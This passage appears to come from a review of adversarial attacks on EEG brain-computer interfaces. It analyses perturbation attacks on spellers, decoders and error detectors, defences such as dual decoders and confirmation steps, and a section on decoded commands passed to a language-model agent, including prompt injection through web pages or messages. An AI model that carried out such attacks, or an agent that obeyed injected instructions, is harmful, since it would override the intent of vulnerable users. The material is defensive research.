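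The attack that most reduces offline accuracy may therefore not be the worst one for a live user. If a perturbation computed for each trial reverses nearly every output of a decoder for imagined left- and right-hand movement, accuracy falls far below chance. But a user who notices the reversal can imagine moving the opposite hand and regain roughly the original accuracy. A universal perturbation that makes the decoder output "left" every time leaves accuracy at 50%, and the user cannot get a "right" output by changing strategy.

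How quickly users would learn is also uncertain. The cursor experiments give the user continuous feedback about direction, whereas a P300 speller with fifteen repeats gives one letter every 31.5 seconds, so a hundred letters would take almost 53 minutes. A wrong letter doesn't show the user how far off the decoder was, or in which direction to correct.

### Constant and intermittent disturbances

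A standard way to model this kind of learning is to assume that the user corrects a fixed fraction k of the last error. If dₜ is the disturbance and cₜ the user's correction, both in degrees, then

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + k(dₜ − cₜ).

With a constant disturbance of 50 degrees and k = 0.05, the remaining error after n trials is 50 × 0.95ⁿ degrees. It falls to about 18 degrees after 20 trials and about 2 degrees after 60, which is consistent with the speeds reported for rotated decoders.

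If the attacker rotates the cursor by 50 degrees on a random fifth of the trials, the user's correction settles at around the average disturbance, 10 degrees. This leaves an error of 40 degrees when the attack is on and causes an error of 10 degrees when it is off. If the rotation is equally likely to go left or right, its average is zero and the user has no constant correction to learn.

A person might do better than this model if they could tell when the attack was on. They could also see a continuous cursor veer off and steer it back before the trial ended, which a user selecting letters cannot do.

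An attacker who interferes only once gives the user no chance to learn. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could wait for a critical moment, when the user is completely unprepared. This seems right, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result. Nobody appears to have compared constant, intermittent and targeted disturbances of the same strength in people using a BCI.

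### Error-related potentials as a safeguard

A user who can't compensate for a mistake may still notice it, and the resulting error-related potential could trigger an automatic correction. The same idea applies to movement. *Feel Your Reach* presents an EEG system that controls an artificial arm by detecting both intended movements and the brain's response to errors.

How much this helps depends on the detector's hit rate h, the share of wrong outputs it catches, and its false-alarm rate f, the share of right outputs it wrongly flags. If the speller is right with probability a and the program deletes every flagged letter, the share of wrong letters in the remaining text is

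(1 − a)(1 − h) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − h)].

In Zhang and Wu's offline tests without an attack, EEGNet classified only 77% of single trials correctly for a familiar person and 63% for a new one. The example below assumes a somewhat better detector, with h = 80% and f = 10%, which are illustrative rates and don't come from a live study.

Subject A's P300 speller, for example, gets 91 of 100 letters right with fifteen repeats. The detector deletes about seven of the nine wrong letters and nine of the 91 right ones. About 84 letters remain, of which two are wrong, so the error rate falls from 9% to about 2%, but the user has to retype the 16 deleted letters.

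The alternative is a delete key on the speller's own grid. Selecting it can also fail, and every failure adds another letter to delete. If N is the average number of selections for each correct letter, then N = 1 + (1 − a) · 2N, which gives

N = 1/(2a − 1).

With 91% accuracy, the delete key requires 1.22 selections per letter, hardly more than the 1.19 needed with the detector, and the finished text has no errors. The detector is more useful with five repeats, when the speller is faster but only 64% accurate. The delete key then requires 3.6 selections per letter and the detector only 1.5, although 11% of the letters left in the text with the detector are wrong. If accuracy falls to 50% or below, the user can't finish a text with the delete key, because mistakes accumulate at least as fast as the user removes them.

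The template attack lowers subject A's accuracy to 4%, so a delete key on the same grid would be useless. The next table shows how the assumed detector would handle 100 letters. In the third row, the attacker reverses the detector's outputs, so that h = 20% and f = 90%. In the last row, the attacker makes the detector report "no error" every time.

| Situation | Right letters left | Wrong letters left | Deleted |
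|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82 | 2 | 16 |
| Attack on the speller | 4 | 19 | 77 |
| Attack on both, detector reversed | 0 | 77 | 23 |
| Attack on both, detector silent | 4 | 96 | 0 |

When only the speller is under attack, most of the letters left after deletion are still wrong. The detector is more useful here as an alarm, because deletions rise from 16 to 77 per 100 letters. If the speller stopped whenever the program had deleted at least five of the last ten letters, and mistakes were independent, about 1% of ten-letter blocks would trigger a stop without an attack and about 99% would with one.

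The alarm fails if the attacker can also perturb the error detector. Reversing the detector's output produces 23 deletions, close to the normal 16, and only about 6% of blocks would trigger the alarm. This attack is realistic because the detector reads the same electrodes as the speller, and the offline attacks described earlier also worked on such detectors. The attacker would have to continue the attack after each letter appears, because the error-related potential occurs then.

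Suppressing the detector would be easier to spot in a long text, because without an attack the chance of no deletions in 20 letters is only about 3%. But an attacker who wants to change one word would only need to suppress it briefly.

Error-related potentials also depend on what the user sees. If malicious software displays the Y the user wanted but sends an N to someone else, the user's brain has no visible mistake to react to.

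### When a second decoder checks the first

Some BCIs may soon pass decoded commands to a language-model agent, a program that can use other software to send a message or make a payment. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, 2026) examined whether such a system could safely act on a command when two decoders agreed on it.

The tests used 5,400 recorded trials from 60 people who moved or imagined moving their left or right fist. Two networks of different designs classified each trial, and the result moved a simulated cursor. The networks were 78% and 79% accurate and disagreed on 17% of clean trials. The attacker knew both networks and used 40 steps of PGD to find one perturbation that pushed both towards the wrong command. No standardised sample could change by more than 0.08, which gave a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 21 dB.

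Requiring the two networks to agree did not stop any of the attacks. In another test, Tai selected 800 trials that both networks had classified correctly, with an average confidence of 96%. The attack changed both outputs in all 800. With a quarter of the budget, 89% of the attacks that fooled the first network also fooled the second.

Let A be the event that the first decoder gives the attacker's command and B the event that the second does. The probability that the system carries out the command is

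P(A) · P(B | A) · P(execute | A and B).

Testing each decoder separately doesn't show how often an attack fools both at once. If an attack fools each decoder on 80% of trials, it could fool both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of trials, or 64% if the failures are independent. Agreement between the decoders on clean trials doesn't determine this rate either, so a designer has to attack both together and record both outputs.

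Tai also tried adversarially trained second decoders and groups of decoders. Attackers with full knowledge of these decoders still succeeded 59–69% of the time, and the system let through fewer than half as many legitimate commands as a single decoder did. Shifting a perturbation by four or eight samples after it was computed reduced its success to about 20%, so an attacker would need good timing or a perturbation designed to tolerate delays.

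An attacker can also target an agent without altering the brain signal, by hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. A monitor that checks only the EEG can't detect this because the EEG is unchanged. In Tai's tests, a rule that recorded where each instruction came from blocked all these attacks but did nothing against altered EEG, which reaches the agent as a normal command from the user.

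Tai repeated the routing test with Claude Opus 4.7 choosing the action and found the same pattern. The model received only the decoded command and some text, so it couldn't detect that the command came from an altered recording. The available actions were harmless placeholders, and the system executed none of the high-impact ones.

### A confirmation from separate data

Asking the user to confirm a command can help if the attacker can't alter the confirmation. Tai simulated the confirmation with a second recorded trial. A separate network had to classify that trial as the same command with a score above a threshold.

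The program sets the threshold using calibration trials in which the person gave the other command. To allow at most 5% false confirmations with 399 such trials, it uses the 380th-lowest score. A new trial of the same kind is equally likely to rank in any of the 400 positions, so its chance of reaching the threshold is at most 20/400, or 5%. This limit holds however strong the attack on the original command is, but it assumes that the new trial comes from the same distribution as the calibration trials.

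The table shows the results in percent for two confirming networks.

| Allowed false confirmations | Small network: attacks confirmed | Small network: genuine confirmations accepted | EEGNet: attacks confirmed | EEGNet: genuine confirmations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 6 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 34 | 4.8 | 37 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 45 | 9.8 | 47 |

The abstract pairs the strictest setting with 15% acceptance, but the detailed results give 6%, as shown here.

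Even at the 5% setting, a user of the small network would need about three attempts to confirm a genuine command. If the system also allowed three attempts for a false command, and the attempts were independent, the chance of a false confirmation would rise from about 5% to 15%. This might be tolerable for a rare bank transfer but not for every movement of a cursor.

When the attacker could also perturb the confirming trial, 99.8% of the false commands were accepted. The separate network made almost no difference, because the attacker controlled its input. A confirmation step therefore needs input from a separate source, such as a switch, an eye tracker or a muscle the user can still move. A second EEG recording helps only if the attacker can't perturb it.

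*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) recommends that when a BCI detects adversarial input, it stop making decisions and ask the patient what to do next. This is sensible if the patient can answer without the BCI, but an attacker may be able to control any answer given through it.

Like the other offline experiments, Tai's study did not test live users. The confirming trial came from someone who had given a command in the original recording session, without seeing any question or proposed action. A live user who saw "Send this message?" might hesitate, refuse or produce an error-related potential. Each person's trials also came from a single day, so the thresholds might not hold after the user removes the headset and puts it back on.

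### How much harm a wrong output can do

The same error rate can be a nuisance in one application and fatal in another, depending largely on whether the user can see a mistake and reverse it in time.

| Application | Can the user notice the error? | What can the user still do? |
|---|---|---|
| Speller, with another way to communicate | Yes, when the letter appears | Delete it, stop or ask for help |
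| Speller as the only means of communication | Yes | Little, if the attack also blocks corrections |
| Wheelchair | Yes, but perhaps too late | Stop the chair, if a separate control exists |
| Software agent | Only if it shows what it will do | Refuse before an irreversible action |
| Diagnosis of consciousness | Usually not | Nothing through the test itself |

A person who can speak or press a key will probably stop using a speller that keeps typing the wrong letters. Zhang and colleagues describe worse outcomes for a patient who has no other way to communicate. The attacker could change the meaning of the patient's sentences, or the patient could give up responding and doctors could conclude that the patient is unable to communicate. Dutta gives the hypothetical example of a speller that turns a "no" into a "yes". That one error could matter more than many misspelled words if the question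 concerned medical treatment.

Carers could check such a speller by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. This would expose an attack that reversed every answer, but an attacker who could tell which question was important could change only that answer and avoid detection.

The main problem in a wheelchair is that the user has little time to correct an error. At one metre per second, the chair moves half a metre before the later part of an error-related potential appears, about 500 milliseconds after the mistake. If the user has to stop the chair by motor imagery and the decoder needs a four-second trial, it travels another four metres. A physical stop button or an obstacle sensor doesn't depend on the EEG and would also protect against ordinary decoding errors. Chen and colleagues also mention military systems, in which a false command could lead to friendly fire.

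Patients may have the least protection during diagnosis. When doctors test someone with a disorder of consciousness, they may ask the person to respond mentally and use a decoder to look for the response. An attack that hides the response could make a conscious patient appear unaware. The patient gets no output, such as a letter or movement, so they have no mistake to correct, and there is no reason to expect an error-related potential. Repeating the test would help with random errors, but a persistent attack would produce the same false result each time. A second test with different equipment, or with another method such as fMRI, would be a better check.
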